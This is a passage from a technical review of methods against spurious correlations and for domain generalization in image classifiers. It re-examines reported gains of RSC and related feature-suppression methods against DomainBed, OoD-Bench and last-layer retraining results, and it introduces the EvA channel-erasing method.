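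More recent evidence adds little. *SAGE* (September 2026) includes MaskTune in a comparison, but its Waterbirds and CelebA figures are repeated from the original MaskTune paper. On a third dataset, it reports worst-group accuracy of 66.3 percent for MaskTune and 64.2 percent for ERM, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs.

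## Accuracy on unseen image domains

MaskTune looked weaker when other researchers chose its settings without knowing the shortcut, and RSC also looked weaker in later tests. In 2020, RSC appeared to raise accuracy on unseen domains in PACS by about five percentage points, but it was nearly equal to ERM there when later researchers tuned both with the same hyperparameter search.

### The gains reported in 2020

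In the usual PACS test, researchers train the network on three of the four domains and test it on the fourth, then repeat this for each domain and average the four results. The photo domain is not entirely unseen, because the networks start from weights pretrained on more than a million photographs in ImageNet.

*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* reports averages over five runs. Its baseline is ordinary training, with figures copied from an earlier paper on a method called JiGen:

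| Test domain | Baseline, ResNet-18 | RSC, ResNet-18 | Baseline, ResNet-50 | RSC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 96.28% | 95.99% | 97.66% | 97.92% |
| Art | 78.96% | 83.43% | 86.20% | 87.89% |
| Cartoons | 73.93% | 80.31% | 78.70% | 82.16% |
| Sketches | 70.59% | 80.85% | 70.63% | 83.35% |
| Average | 79.94% | 85.15% | 83.29% | 87.83% |

Sketches account for about half of RSC's gain with ResNet-18 and 70 percent of it with ResNet-50. They have no colour and little texture, so a network that relies on either has to use outlines instead. The two baselines are almost equally accurate on sketches, so the larger network did not help by itself. On photos, the baselines were already above 96 percent, which left RSC little to improve.

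Huang and colleagues also found gains on other datasets. On VLCS, whose four domains are four collections of photographs, RSC raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, from 72.76 to 75.43 percent. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles, ResNet-18 reached 63.12 percent with RSC and 61.20 percent with JiGen. In the ImageNet-Sketch test, a network trains on ImageNet photographs and then classifies sketches of the same 1,000 classes. RSC raised AlexNet's accuracy on this test from 12.04 to 16.12 percent.

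RSC also helped on ordinary ImageNet, where the test images come from the same source as the training images. Accuracy rose from 76.13 to 77.18 percent with ResNet-50, and by 0.86 and 0.58 points with the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. This suggests part of RSC's benefit is general regularization, similar to dropout. Extra training may also have contributed, since the baselines use the models distributed with PyTorch and the paper does not make clear whether they received the same 80 epochs of finetuning as the RSC networks.

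### Re-running the original code

Other researchers got smaller gains from the official code. With ResNet-18 on PACS, re-runs by Schmidt and by Michalkiewicz and colleagues were about one to two points below the published accuracy. *Permuted AdaIN* (2020) reports an even lower accuracy, 81.67 percent, from a run with the default settings. All three results exceed the published baseline of 79.94 percent, but by 1.7 to 4.0 points instead of the published 5.2.

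The baseline is uncertain by almost a percentage point. Three papers credit their ResNet-18 baseline accuracy to the JiGen paper but give it as 79.94 percent (the RSC paper), 79.72 percent (*Permuted AdaIN*) and 79.05 percent (Schmidt).

With ResNet-50, RSC reached 84.38 percent accuracy in the *Permuted AdaIN* re-run, only 1.1 points above the baseline. It beat the baseline by 11.7 points on sketches and 1.4 points on cartoons, but was 3.9 points worse on photos and 4.8 points worse on art. One would expect this pattern if RSC makes a network rely less on colour and texture, which help it recognize paintings and photographs but are missing from sketches.

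The RSC team warns that results depend on the set-up and random seed, which may explain why the re-runs differ from one another. It is a weaker explanation for why they all, including Schmidt's five runs, fall below the published 85.15 percent, because a change of seed should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it.

### DomainBed

Re-running one method doesn't solve the problem that each paper tunes its own method and copies the other results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of programs that trains and compares methods under the same rules. For each method and test domain, it tries 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size. It then repeats the whole search twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and computes error bars from the three rounds. On PACS, this requires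 training 240 networks per method.

The next question is how to pick the best of the 20 combinations, which researchers call model selection. In domain generalization, they are not supposed to have validation images from the test domain. DomainBed offers three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside 20 percent of the images from each training domain and picks the network that is most accurate on them. This works well if accuracy on familiar domains predicts accuracy on the new one.
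- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** imitates the arrival of a new domain. If sketches are the test domain, it trains three networks for each combination, leaving out photos, art or cartoons in turn, and averages their accuracy on the domain left out. It then trains a final network on all three domains with the best combination.
- **Oracle selection** uses images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, and they limit it to one look at the fully trained network for each combination.

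Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its designers specify such a rule. They also found that carefully tuned ERM was hard to beat. With ResNet-50 and training-domain validation, ERM reached 85.7 percent on PACS, compared with 84.5 percent for the best earlier result they list. None of the eight other methods in their first comparison beat ERM's average by more than one point.

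RSC was not among those eight. Schmidt added it to DomainBed and tested it with ResNet-50, and Chen and colleagues later tested it with ResNet-18. Both tests used training-domain validation. The datasets included Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations, and DomainNet, which has 586,575 images of 345 classes in six styles.

| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-50 | RSC, ResNet-50 | ERM, ResNet-18 | RSC, ResNet-18 |
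|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2% | 85.2 ± 0.9% | 79.8 ± 0.4% | 80.5 ± 0.2% |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4% | 77.1 ± 0.5% | 75.8 ± 0.2% | 75.4 ± 0.3% |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3% | 65.5 ± 0.9% | 60.6 ± 0.2% | 58.4 ± 0.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8% | 46.6 ± 1.0% | 38.8 ± 1.0% | 39.4 ± 1.3% |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1% | 38.9 ± 0.5% | 35.3 ± 0.1% | 27.9 ± 2.0% |
| Average | 63.3% | 62.7% | 58.1% | 56.3% |

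On PACS, RSC is 0.7 points ahead with ResNet-18 and 0.3 points behind with ResNet-50. The first difference barely exceeds the two error bars combined, and the second is well within them. The differences on VLCS and Terra Incognita are also too small to show which method is more accurate.

In the clearest differences between RSC and ERM, RSC is less accurate. With ResNet-18, it is 7.4 points behind ERM on DomainNet and 2.2 points behind on Office-Home. With ResNet-50, it is 2.0 points behind on DomainNet. Training time may be part of the reason, because muting features may slow learning and Chen and colleagues trained every network for 5,000 steps, which is short for a dataset as large as DomainNet. The number of classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since RSC improved accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet after 80 epochs.

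### Why the gain shrank

A stronger baseline partly explains why RSC's gain disappeared, but only for the larger network. With ResNet-50, baseline accuracy on PACS rose from 83.29 percent in the 2020 comparison to 85.5 percent in DomainBed, while RSC's accuracy fell from 87.83 to 85.2 percent. Each change accounts for about half of the loss. With ResNet-18, the baseline barely changed, from 79.94 to 79.8 percent, while RSC fell from 85.15 to 80.5 percent.

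Part of that fall appeared before any change in the rules, when other people ran the official code and got lower results. The rest must come from differences in training, augmentation and the choice of settings.

#### Training

Huang and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent and lowered the learning rate near the end. DomainBed uses the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate and holds back a fifth of the training images for validation. Such details can matter more than the method. Schmidt observed that tuning the learning rate schedule improved accuracy more than switching to a better method.

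Schmidt's variant of RSC, DivCAM-S, reached 84.10 percent accuracy on PACS with ResNet-18 when he tuned it outside DomainBed, but 82.1 percent under DomainBed's rules. RSC might therefore also do better with more careful training than DomainBed allows. ERM might too, so this result does not restore the original gap between them.

#### Augmentation

Augmentation alters training images at random. The 2020 experiments on PACS cropped images slightly, flipped them, and converted one in ten to greyscale. DomainBed crops more freely and also varies the colours. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as feature removal, because a network cannot rely on a property that keeps changing while the label stays the same. Varying the colours therefore removes some of the features that RSC is meant to suppress automatically, so RSC has less to add.

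Stronger augmentation can match RSC's gain without muting any neurons. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) repainted training images in the style of other training images, which changes colour and texture but mostly preserves shape. With this augmentation, ordinary training of AlexNet averaged 77.31 percent accuracy on PACS, compared with 76.05 percent for RSC in the 2020 paper. The augmented model scored 76.47 percent on sketches, almost ten points better than RSC, but was 2.5 points worse on photos.

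*Permuted AdaIN* makes a similar change inside the network by occasionally swapping the mean and spread of each channel's activations between images, which mixes up their overall colour and contrast. Its accuracy was 82.51 percent with ResNet-18 and 85.36 percent with ResNet-50, about one point higher than in the same paper's re-runs of RSC. Neither method looks for the features that the network relies on most. Because randomly disturbing colour and texture can also improve accuracy on sketches, such a gain is weak evidence that RSC works by finding dominant features.

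#### Choice of settings

Huang and colleagues chose the settings for their main results by accuracy on the test domains, and their paper describes no separate validation set. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points as they made these choices. Some of that rise may reflect real improvements to the method, but the test images are no longer an independent check.

Picking the best of several results overstates accuracy even if all the settings are equally good. Average accuracy varies across Schmidt's five runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the mean of five such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If ten equally good settings each had a mean like this, the highest would be about 0.4 points too high. The 2020 paper compared roughly ten settings on PACS, so such luck explains little of a 5.2-point gain.

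A larger advantage can come from finding settings that suit the test domain. In Schmidt's ResNet-50 results on PACS, switching from training-domain validation to oracle selection raised RSC's accuracy from 85.2 to 86.2 percent and ERM's from 85.5 to 86.7 percent. Both methods gained about a point, and ERM stayed ahead.

The effect was larger in one of Schmidt's ResNet-18 experiments. DivCAM-C, a variant that chooses which images to mute in the same way as RSC, scored 80.3 percent with training-domain validation and 83.6 percent with oracle selection. The search covered a wider range of learning rates than usual, so a poor choice could do more harm. The 3.3-point difference is still large compared with the gains reported in this field. A comparison can therefore favour one method solely because its settings were chosen on the test domain and its competitor's were not.

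These explanations overlap, so their contributions cannot be added. Separating them would require training RSC and ERM with each combination of optimizer, augmentation and selection rule.

### How far to trust the common rules

*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and seeds produce different settings from those used for its published results. This affects the ResNet-50 comparison, because Schmidt ran RSC himself but took the ERM figures from DomainBed. The two methods therefore had the same number of attempts, but not necessarily the same learning rates and batch sizes.

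The size of the search also matters. Chen and colleagues searched five combinations instead of 20 for ResNet-50, and report ERM accuracy of 83.1 ± 0.9 percent on PACS, more than two points below Schmidt's figure. A method that scored 85 percent would look clearly better than Chen's baseline but slightly worse than Schmidt's.

DivCAM-S changes how RSC mutes features, which appears to remove most of the harm to accuracy but still does no better than ordinary training (ERM). It scores each position by combining gradients with activations, which avoids the identical scores in the spatial version of RSC. It also mutes features in more images as training proceeds. Under DomainBed's rules with ResNet-50, DivCAM-S averaged 63.4 percent accuracy over the five datasets, compared with 62.7 percent for RSC and 63.3 percent for ERM. On DomainNet it reached 40.7 percent, almost two points above RSC.

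All these RSC results come from AlexNet and ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, so they are a poor guide to how RSC would perform with the much larger pretrained networks now in use, which may already have learned features that work across many styles. Comparisons with other methods suggest that pretraining can leave little room for improvement. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested a new method on PACS but did not include RSC. With a frozen ResNet-18, their method averaged 64.3 percent and ERM averaged 62.2 percent. When they trained the whole network and tested it on photos, their method scored 95.0 percent and ERM scored 95.1 percent. They attribute the lack of improvement to the similarity between the test photos and ImageNet. They also report choosing the strength of their method's penalty by accuracy on the test domain, so the two-point gain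 with the frozen network may be partly due to model selection.

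## Evidence that suppressed networks still learn shortcuts

PACS is a weak test of reliance on shortcuts. In a stronger test, the spurious feature is still present in the test images but is associated with a different class than in training. OoD-Bench includes three datasets of this kind, and Ye and colleagues found that RSC was less accurate than ERM on two of them.

### RSC under diversity and correlation shift

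Ye and colleagues compared 16 methods, including ERM, on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. They used ResNet-18 for every dataset except Colored MNIST, which needed only a small two-layer network. They chose settings with DomainBed's three rounds of random search. The figures below are means and standard errors over the best result from each round. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from five hospitals.

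| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | RSC | RSC's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0% | 82.8 ± 0.4% | +1 |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 63.3 ± 0.2% | 62.9 ± 0.4% | −1 |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9% | 43.6 ± 0.5% | +1 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7 ± 0.1% | 94.9 ± 0.2% | +1 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 ± 0.9% | 28.6 ± 1.5% | −1 |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2 ± 0.6% | 85.9 ± 0.2% | −1 |
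| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 ± 1.6% | 74.3 ± 1.9% | +1 |

A method scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it is inside. Under diversity shift, RSC's accuracy averages 71.1 percent and ERM's 70.5 percent, and RSC's total score of +2 ties for the best of the 16 methods. Under correlation shift, RSC's total score is −1. The published table lists RSC's average accuracy there as 61.4 percent, but RSC's three accuracies average 62.9 percent, almost the same as ERM's 63.1 percent.

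The scores make the differences look clearer than they are because they ignore RSC's error bars. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so almost any difference there earns a point. Counting both methods' error bars, the results differ by more than two standard errors only on PACS, where RSC is 1.3 points ahead, and on CelebA, where it is 1.3 points behind. Even these differences are tentative, since each standard error comes from only three searches.

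CelebA is the more relevant of the two. Blond men and non-blond women make up 4 to 8 percent of the images in the two training sets but half of the test images. Relying less on gender should therefore increase a network's test accuracy, but RSC reduced it.

A smaller experiment gives similar evidence. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet classes, and Ye and colleagues estimate that it differs from the original mainly by correlation shift. ERM reached 32.4 percent accuracy on it and RSC 28.3 percent. Both figures are low for this dataset, so the networks may not have finished learning. Muting can slow learning, which could explain some of the gap.

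### Why 29 percent means the network follows colour

Colored MNIST has two classes, so random guessing scores 50 percent. A digit's shape predicts its label equally well in training and in the test, so a network that relied on shape would score above 50 percent. Only the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test, so a network that scores well below 50 percent must be following colour in many images.

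In the dataset's standard design, colour matches the label for 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. A model that read every digit correctly would score 75 percent, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. If every prediction followed either colour or a correct reading of the digit, RSC's accuracy of 28.6 percent would mean that 71 percent of its predictions followed colour. The same calculation gives 69 percent for ERM.

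Ye and colleagues chose the settings for this dataset using images from the test distribution, which favours networks that ignore colour, but RSC's accuracy still stayed far below 50 percent. Invariant risk minimization reached 60.2 percent with settings chosen the same way. Unlike RSC, it uses the difference in how reliably colour predicts the label in the two training sets. However, it did worse than ERM on CelebA, a dataset of faces.

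### A muted feature returns at test time

RSC mutes features only during training. Suppose a network's output is 2s + c, where s is a spurious feature, c is a core feature, and each is +1 or −1. A positive output means class +1. In training the two features agree, so if RSC mutes s, the output is c, which still gives the right class, and the network seems not to need the shortcut. Nothing is muted at test time, so an image with s = −1 and c = +1 gives an output of −1, and the prediction is wrong even though the network has learned the core feature.

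Muting s for longer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a method always mutes the feature with the larger weight, and training uses the logistic loss, a step size of 1, and starting weights of 2 for s and 1 for c. The method mutes s for six steps, while the weight of c rises to 2.09. The next step mutes c and raises the weight of s to 2.12. From then on, the method alternates between muting s and muting c, and their weights stay almost equal. When the two features indicate different classes in a test image, they nearly cancel, and the prediction depends on which weight happens to be larger. For the network to ignore s, it needs training images in which s indicates the wrong class.

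Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show that real networks can be in the same position. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50, 95 or 100 percent of images, and on a version with plain grey backgrounds. The network's output for an image was roughly the sum of a part from the background and a part from the bird, much like 2s + c. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

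| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognizes birds on a plain grey background almost as well as any other network. It fails in ordinary scenes because the background influences its prediction more than the bird does.

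The last row is the most relevant to suppression. Training on grey backgrounds is like muting the background perfectly in every image, yet accuracy still fell from 95.5 to 75.2 percent when the backgrounds came back. The network did better when the backgrounds were present but uninformative, as in the first row. RSC's muting is far less complete, and its recommended settings leave two thirds of the images untouched.

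*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that spurious features remain in a network even after it has learned the core feature well, and that their last-layer weights stay stable, especially when the spurious correlation is strong.

### Copied shortcuts

A shortcut can also remain during training if more units carry it than the method mutes. For example, if 256 of the 512 channels at the end of ResNet-18 respond to grass, at least 85 stay active, because RSC mutes only about 171.

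Suppose the 256 channels contribute equally to a margin of 6. The 85 that remain after muting supply a margin of 2, which gives the network 88 percent confidence from the grass alone. The factor g, which scales every correction to the weights, is then 0.12, compared with 0.002 without muting and 0.50 if muting had removed the grass completely. Partial muting therefore still pushes the network to learn the cow's shape, but g is only about a quarter of what it would be with complete removal.

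Muting channels during training may also create the copies. An extra grass channel lowers the loss whenever RSC mutes the others, and the network's earlier layers already detect grass. Copying that feature may be easier than learning a new one for shape.

The closest evidence comes from random dropout. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained small networks to decide whether groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones, then estimated how many features each network encoded. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, rewrote the activations as combinations of features of which only a few are active at once. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

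F = exp(−Σ over i of p_i log p_i).

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the four count as about 1.2.

Dropout cut this number by up to half, and accuracy fell too. The paper suggests that copying is the reason but does not count the copies. Its widest network had only 128 hidden units, a quarter of the channel count at the end of ResNet-18, so this is indirect evidence about RSC at best.

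### When the next feature is another shortcut

Even if muting removes a shortcut completely, the easiest feature left may be a second shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the car in 95 percent of training images, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car. Both clues are wrong in only 0.25 percent of training images.

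The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses when one or both clues are wrong, compared with its accuracy on images like those in training. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups of images with the highest loss, so it needs labels for the shortcuts. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs, and Pezeshki and colleagues designed it to counter gradient starvation.

| Method | Labelled shortcuts | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
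|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | None | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Group DRO with labels for only the background made the network much less sensitive to the background and more than twice as sensitive to the object. The reverse happened with labels for only the object. Spectral decoupling did not make either loss worse, but it hardly changed the network's reliance on the background.

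Li and colleagues did not test RSC, but their results from ordinary training suggest that it would face shortcuts whose influence changes during training. After the first pass through the data, the network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6 percent of validation images and with the object in 60.6 percent. After the second pass, both figures were about 71 percent. Methods that identify the shortcut at a fixed point in training picked out the background or the object, depending on the point used. RSC has the advantage of choosing its mask again at every step, so it could follow such a change. But it has no means of distinguishing the car from a shortcut, so it would mute the car after the shortcuts.

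Shortcuts of this kind also occur in ordinary data. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, and the network misclassified some of the images as cartons. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, a remedy for a different shortcut, made the network rely slightly more on the watermark.

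Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model. Each feature has a strength, and the margin for a group of images is

margin = core strength + strengths of the shortcuts that are right − strengths of those that are wrong.

Removing a shortcut in training removes its strength from the sum that gives the margin. Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. When only the watermark is wrong, the margin is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the prediction is right. After training removes the background, the margin is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the prediction for the same images is wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. For images with both clues wrong, the margin improves from −3.5 to −0.5. The model implies that removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy in other groups. It also implies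 that a method can leave some shortcuts in place if the core feature is stronger than all of them combined.

Alavi tested this by editing the training images so that a shortcut no longer predicted the label, which is a cleaner intervention than muting units. On bird photographs with a misleading background, watermark or both, removing one shortcut lowered accuracy by 3.8 or 5.7 points, depending on which was removed, on images where only the other shortcut pointed to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 percent to 85.8 or 93.4 percent with one shortcut removed, and to 98.2 percent with both removed.

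The losses were much larger in a test with eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four pointed to the wrong answer. The same test showed that any method that looks for shortcuts by their effect on predictions can miss them. With eight shortcuts pointing to the same answer, changing one rarely changed the prediction. In three of five runs, a search for changed predictions found no shortcuts. Measuring the change in the network's raw output found all eight.

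*MiMu* (2025) extends such tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and adds watermarks as a second shortcut to image datasets that have only one. It reports that a method designed for several shortcuts can improve accuracy on unfamiliar data without reducing it on familiar data. The effect that Li and colleagues describe is therefore common but not inevitable.

### Strong features can be core features

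RSC and the activation-based methods rank units by the size of a gradient or an activation. Experiments with text classifiers show that this size has little to do with whether a feature is spurious. In each experiment, two features predicted the label perfectly. In one, the first class contained only Spanish code and the second only English prose. Testing the trained classifier on Spanish prose and English code, which separates the two features, showed that it had learned to recognize the language, not whether the text was code.

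The experiments covered 37 features in 663 pairs, and a single strength value for each feature was enough to predict most outcomes. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs correctly predicted a pair's winner in 92.4 percent of cases for fine-tuned classifiers, in which training changes the whole language model. For probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen model's activations, the figure was 96.5 percent.

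For probes, a short calculation explains where strength comes from. Let a be the change in the average activations when a passage switches from English to Spanish, and b the change when it switches from prose to code. A probe trained to separate Spanish code from English prose points roughly in the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the two classes, so the probe gives it a score of

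(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2.

The probe follows language if a is longer than b, and code if b is longer. The formula doesn't depend on which feature the probe is meant to recognize, so language has the same strength whether it is spurious, as when the task is to find code, or core, as when the task is to identify languages.

In fine-tuned classifiers, a feature's strength matched its activations less closely. Some features, such as a random string planted in the text, influenced the classifier more than their activations would suggest, so activation size is an imperfect guide even to which feature will dominate. Muting strong features might help a classifier meant to detect lies, since lying and flattery were among the weakest features, but it would hurt one meant to identify languages.

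A network's strongest responses can also fail to reveal a shortcut it uses. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network on simple shapes, with squares usually on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then ranked images by the network's output for "square". The top six were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the shortcut. Six images with outputs near zero included three with other shapes on the left, where squares had usually been in training.

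To find images that break a shortcut, O'Mahony and colleagues collected images with middling outputs, clustered them, inspected the clusters by eye, and retrained the last layer on a balanced selection. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4 to 87.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 47.8 to 85.5 percent on CelebA. They studied class outputs, not the hidden units that Max-drop or RSC would mute, so their result doesn't show that moderately active units encode shortcuts, but it does suggest that high activation is a poor way to find them.

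### What ordinary training already learns

The main counterevidence comes from NICO, where RSC beat ERM by 2.2 points. The background points to the wrong class in 90 percent of the test images, so a network that followed only the background would score 10 percent. Both RSC and ERM must therefore have relied largely on the animals and vehicles. But RSC's lead could easily be chance, because it amounts to about nine of the 400 test images and the combined standard error is 2.5 points.

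If RSC's gain on NICO is real, the starting weights may help explain it. NICO is the only set of photographs in OoD-Bench for which Ye and colleagues did not start from ImageNet weights, because its animals and vehicles overlap with ImageNet's classes. A network that starts from random weights has more to learn about the objects, so forcing it to learn more features could be more useful. But the Colored MNIST network also started from random weights, and RSC did not help it.

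Many pretrained networks may have little left to learn from suppression. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training often learns the core features but gives them too little weight in the last layer. They freeze the rest of the network and retrain only that layer, on a small set of images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Alavi later compared this method with ERM, also using a pretrained ResNet-50. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1 to 92.2 percent on Waterbirds, from 44.8 to 89.9 percent on CelebA and from 20.0 to 86.9 percent on UrbanCars.

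Li and colleagues got a much weaker result on UrbanCars. Even with labels for both shortcuts, their retrained network lost 45.2 points when both shortcuts were misleading. The choice of retraining images may be one reason, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the original training images works much less well than using new ones.

The finding seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the complex features entirely. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated that kind of experiment without pretraining, pairing an easy digit with a harder image below it. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong, as Shah and colleagues would expect. Yet a linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer could still identify the harder image with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, though not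 reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the correlation between digit and label was 99 or 95 percent, the classifier could identify even the photographs almost as accurately as it could from a network trained on them alone.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* applies the same test to more image and text datasets, and also finds that networks that rely on spurious features still learn core features under ordinary training. The theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), however, implies that this happens only if the core features are much less noisy than the spurious ones, meaning that they leave much less of the label unexplained. Waterbirds easily meets this condition because the bird determines the label, while the background doesn't match it in 5 percent of images. A dataset of medical scans with ambiguous diagnoses and clear hospital tags might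 not meet it.

In Alavi's experiment with bird photographs and a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7 percent, close to the 98.2 percent from retraining the whole network. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, four strong shortcuts and a network that started from random weights, it gave only 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 percent from retraining the whole network. That network had not learned features that distinguished cats from dogs well enough for a new last layer to use. In both cases, the retraining images had to break the link between the shortcuts and the label, which RSC's masks do not do.

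## Suppressing units identified as spurious

RSC can suppress the core feature as easily as the shortcut, because it ranks features only by their influence on the output. Several later methods first gather evidence about which units carry the spurious feature, either from images in which the shortcut fails, from labels for the spurious feature, or from a person who has inspected the units. Some methods have no such evidence and rely on an assumption about how shortcuts behave.

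### EvA: erasing channels after training

*Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) introduces EvA, a method that modifies the last layer of a network after ordinary training. In this layer, each channel has a separate weight for each class. EvA scores every combination of channel and class, sets the weights of the most suspicious combinations to zero, and retrains the layer's remaining weights. The rest of the network stays frozen.

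EvA has two scores. The first, consistency, needs unbiased images, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. It compares a channel's activations in the two sets of images of a class:

consistency = −distance(activations in training images, activations in unbiased images).

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which for two equally long lists of numbers is the average gap between entries at the same position after sorting both. A channel that responds to grass is active in nearly all the training images of cows but in fewer of the unbiased ones, so its consistency is low.

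The second score, evidence energy, needs only the training images:

evidence energy = −average of (p × w × z),

where z is the channel's activation, w is its weight for the class, and p is the probability that the network gives to that class. EvA erases the channels with the lowest values, which are those that contribute most to confident predictions.

Suppose a network has four channels and gives each training image of a cow a 98 percent probability of being a cow:

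| Channel | Average activation | Weight for "cow" | Evidence energy | Distance from unbiased images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.94 | 1.25 |
| Horns | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.57 | 0.25 |
| Legs | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.88 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The grass channel has activations of 2, 3, 3 and 4 in four training images and 0, 0, 3 and 4 in four unbiased ones, two of which show cows on a beach. The gaps are 2, 3, 0 and 0, and the distance is their average, 1.25. If EvA erases a quarter of the channels, it erases the grass channel with either score.

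Suppose the horns channel has an average activation of 4 in both sets of images. Its evidence energy falls to −3.14, so that score erases horns and keeps grass. Consistency still selects grass for erasure, because cows have horns whatever the background. Apart from the factor p, evidence energy is the product of activation and gradient, averaged over a class. EvA-E, the version of EvA that uses it, therefore shares RSC's assumption that the dominant feature is spurious. The theory behind EvA-E is correspondingly weak, since He and colleagues prove only that, in a simplified linear network whose spurious feature is less noisy than the core one, the channel relying more on the spurious feature has a better than even chance of getting the lower score.

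In the last step, EvA fixes the weight from grass to "cow" at zero and relearns the others. With two classes, this relearning can restore the link through the other class. If the other class is "camel", a new weight of −1.0 from grass to "camel" would favour "cow" on images with grass as much as the erased weight did. EvA-E retrains on the original images, where such a weight still lowers the loss. EvA-C, the version that uses consistency, retrains on unbiased images, where restoring the link doesn't help reduce the loss.

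The results suggest that retraining doesn't fully restore the shortcut in practice. These figures are for ResNet-18. For CelebA they give accuracy on the images that break the link between gender and hair colour, and for Waterbirds worst-group accuracy:

| Method | BAR | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.51% | 52.52% | 63.74% |
| SIFER | 72.08% | 88.04% | 77.22% |
| EvA-E | 73.70% | 88.74% | 81.31% |
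| Retraining the whole last layer | 83.23% | 90.11% | 83.32% |
| EvA-C | 89.43% | 90.39% | 86.70% |

EvA-C and last-layer retraining both learn from validation images, so the gap between them is the fairest measure of what erasing adds. It is 6.2 points on BAR, 3.4 on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. BAR has no validation set, so He and colleagues used half of its test images as one. Both methods therefore trained on the same kind of images they were tested on for BAR.

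EvA-E does not train on validation images, but in these experiments they were used to choose how many channels it erased. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell steeply once EvA-E erased more than half of the channels. As with SIFER, the validation set can also determine which feature survives. In a test with coloured digits, EvA relied on shape or colour, whichever the validation labels followed.

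EvA-E seems to depend less on unbiased tuning images than some other methods do. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 86.6 percent when He and colleagues tuned it on unbiased images and 85.8 percent when they tuned it by average accuracy on biased ones. The same change lowered the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images an initial network gets wrong, from 86.7 to 62.5 percent.

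*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) also looks for units responsible for spurious predictions in a trained network and regulates them without labels for the spurious feature.

### FairDropout: giving exceptions their own units

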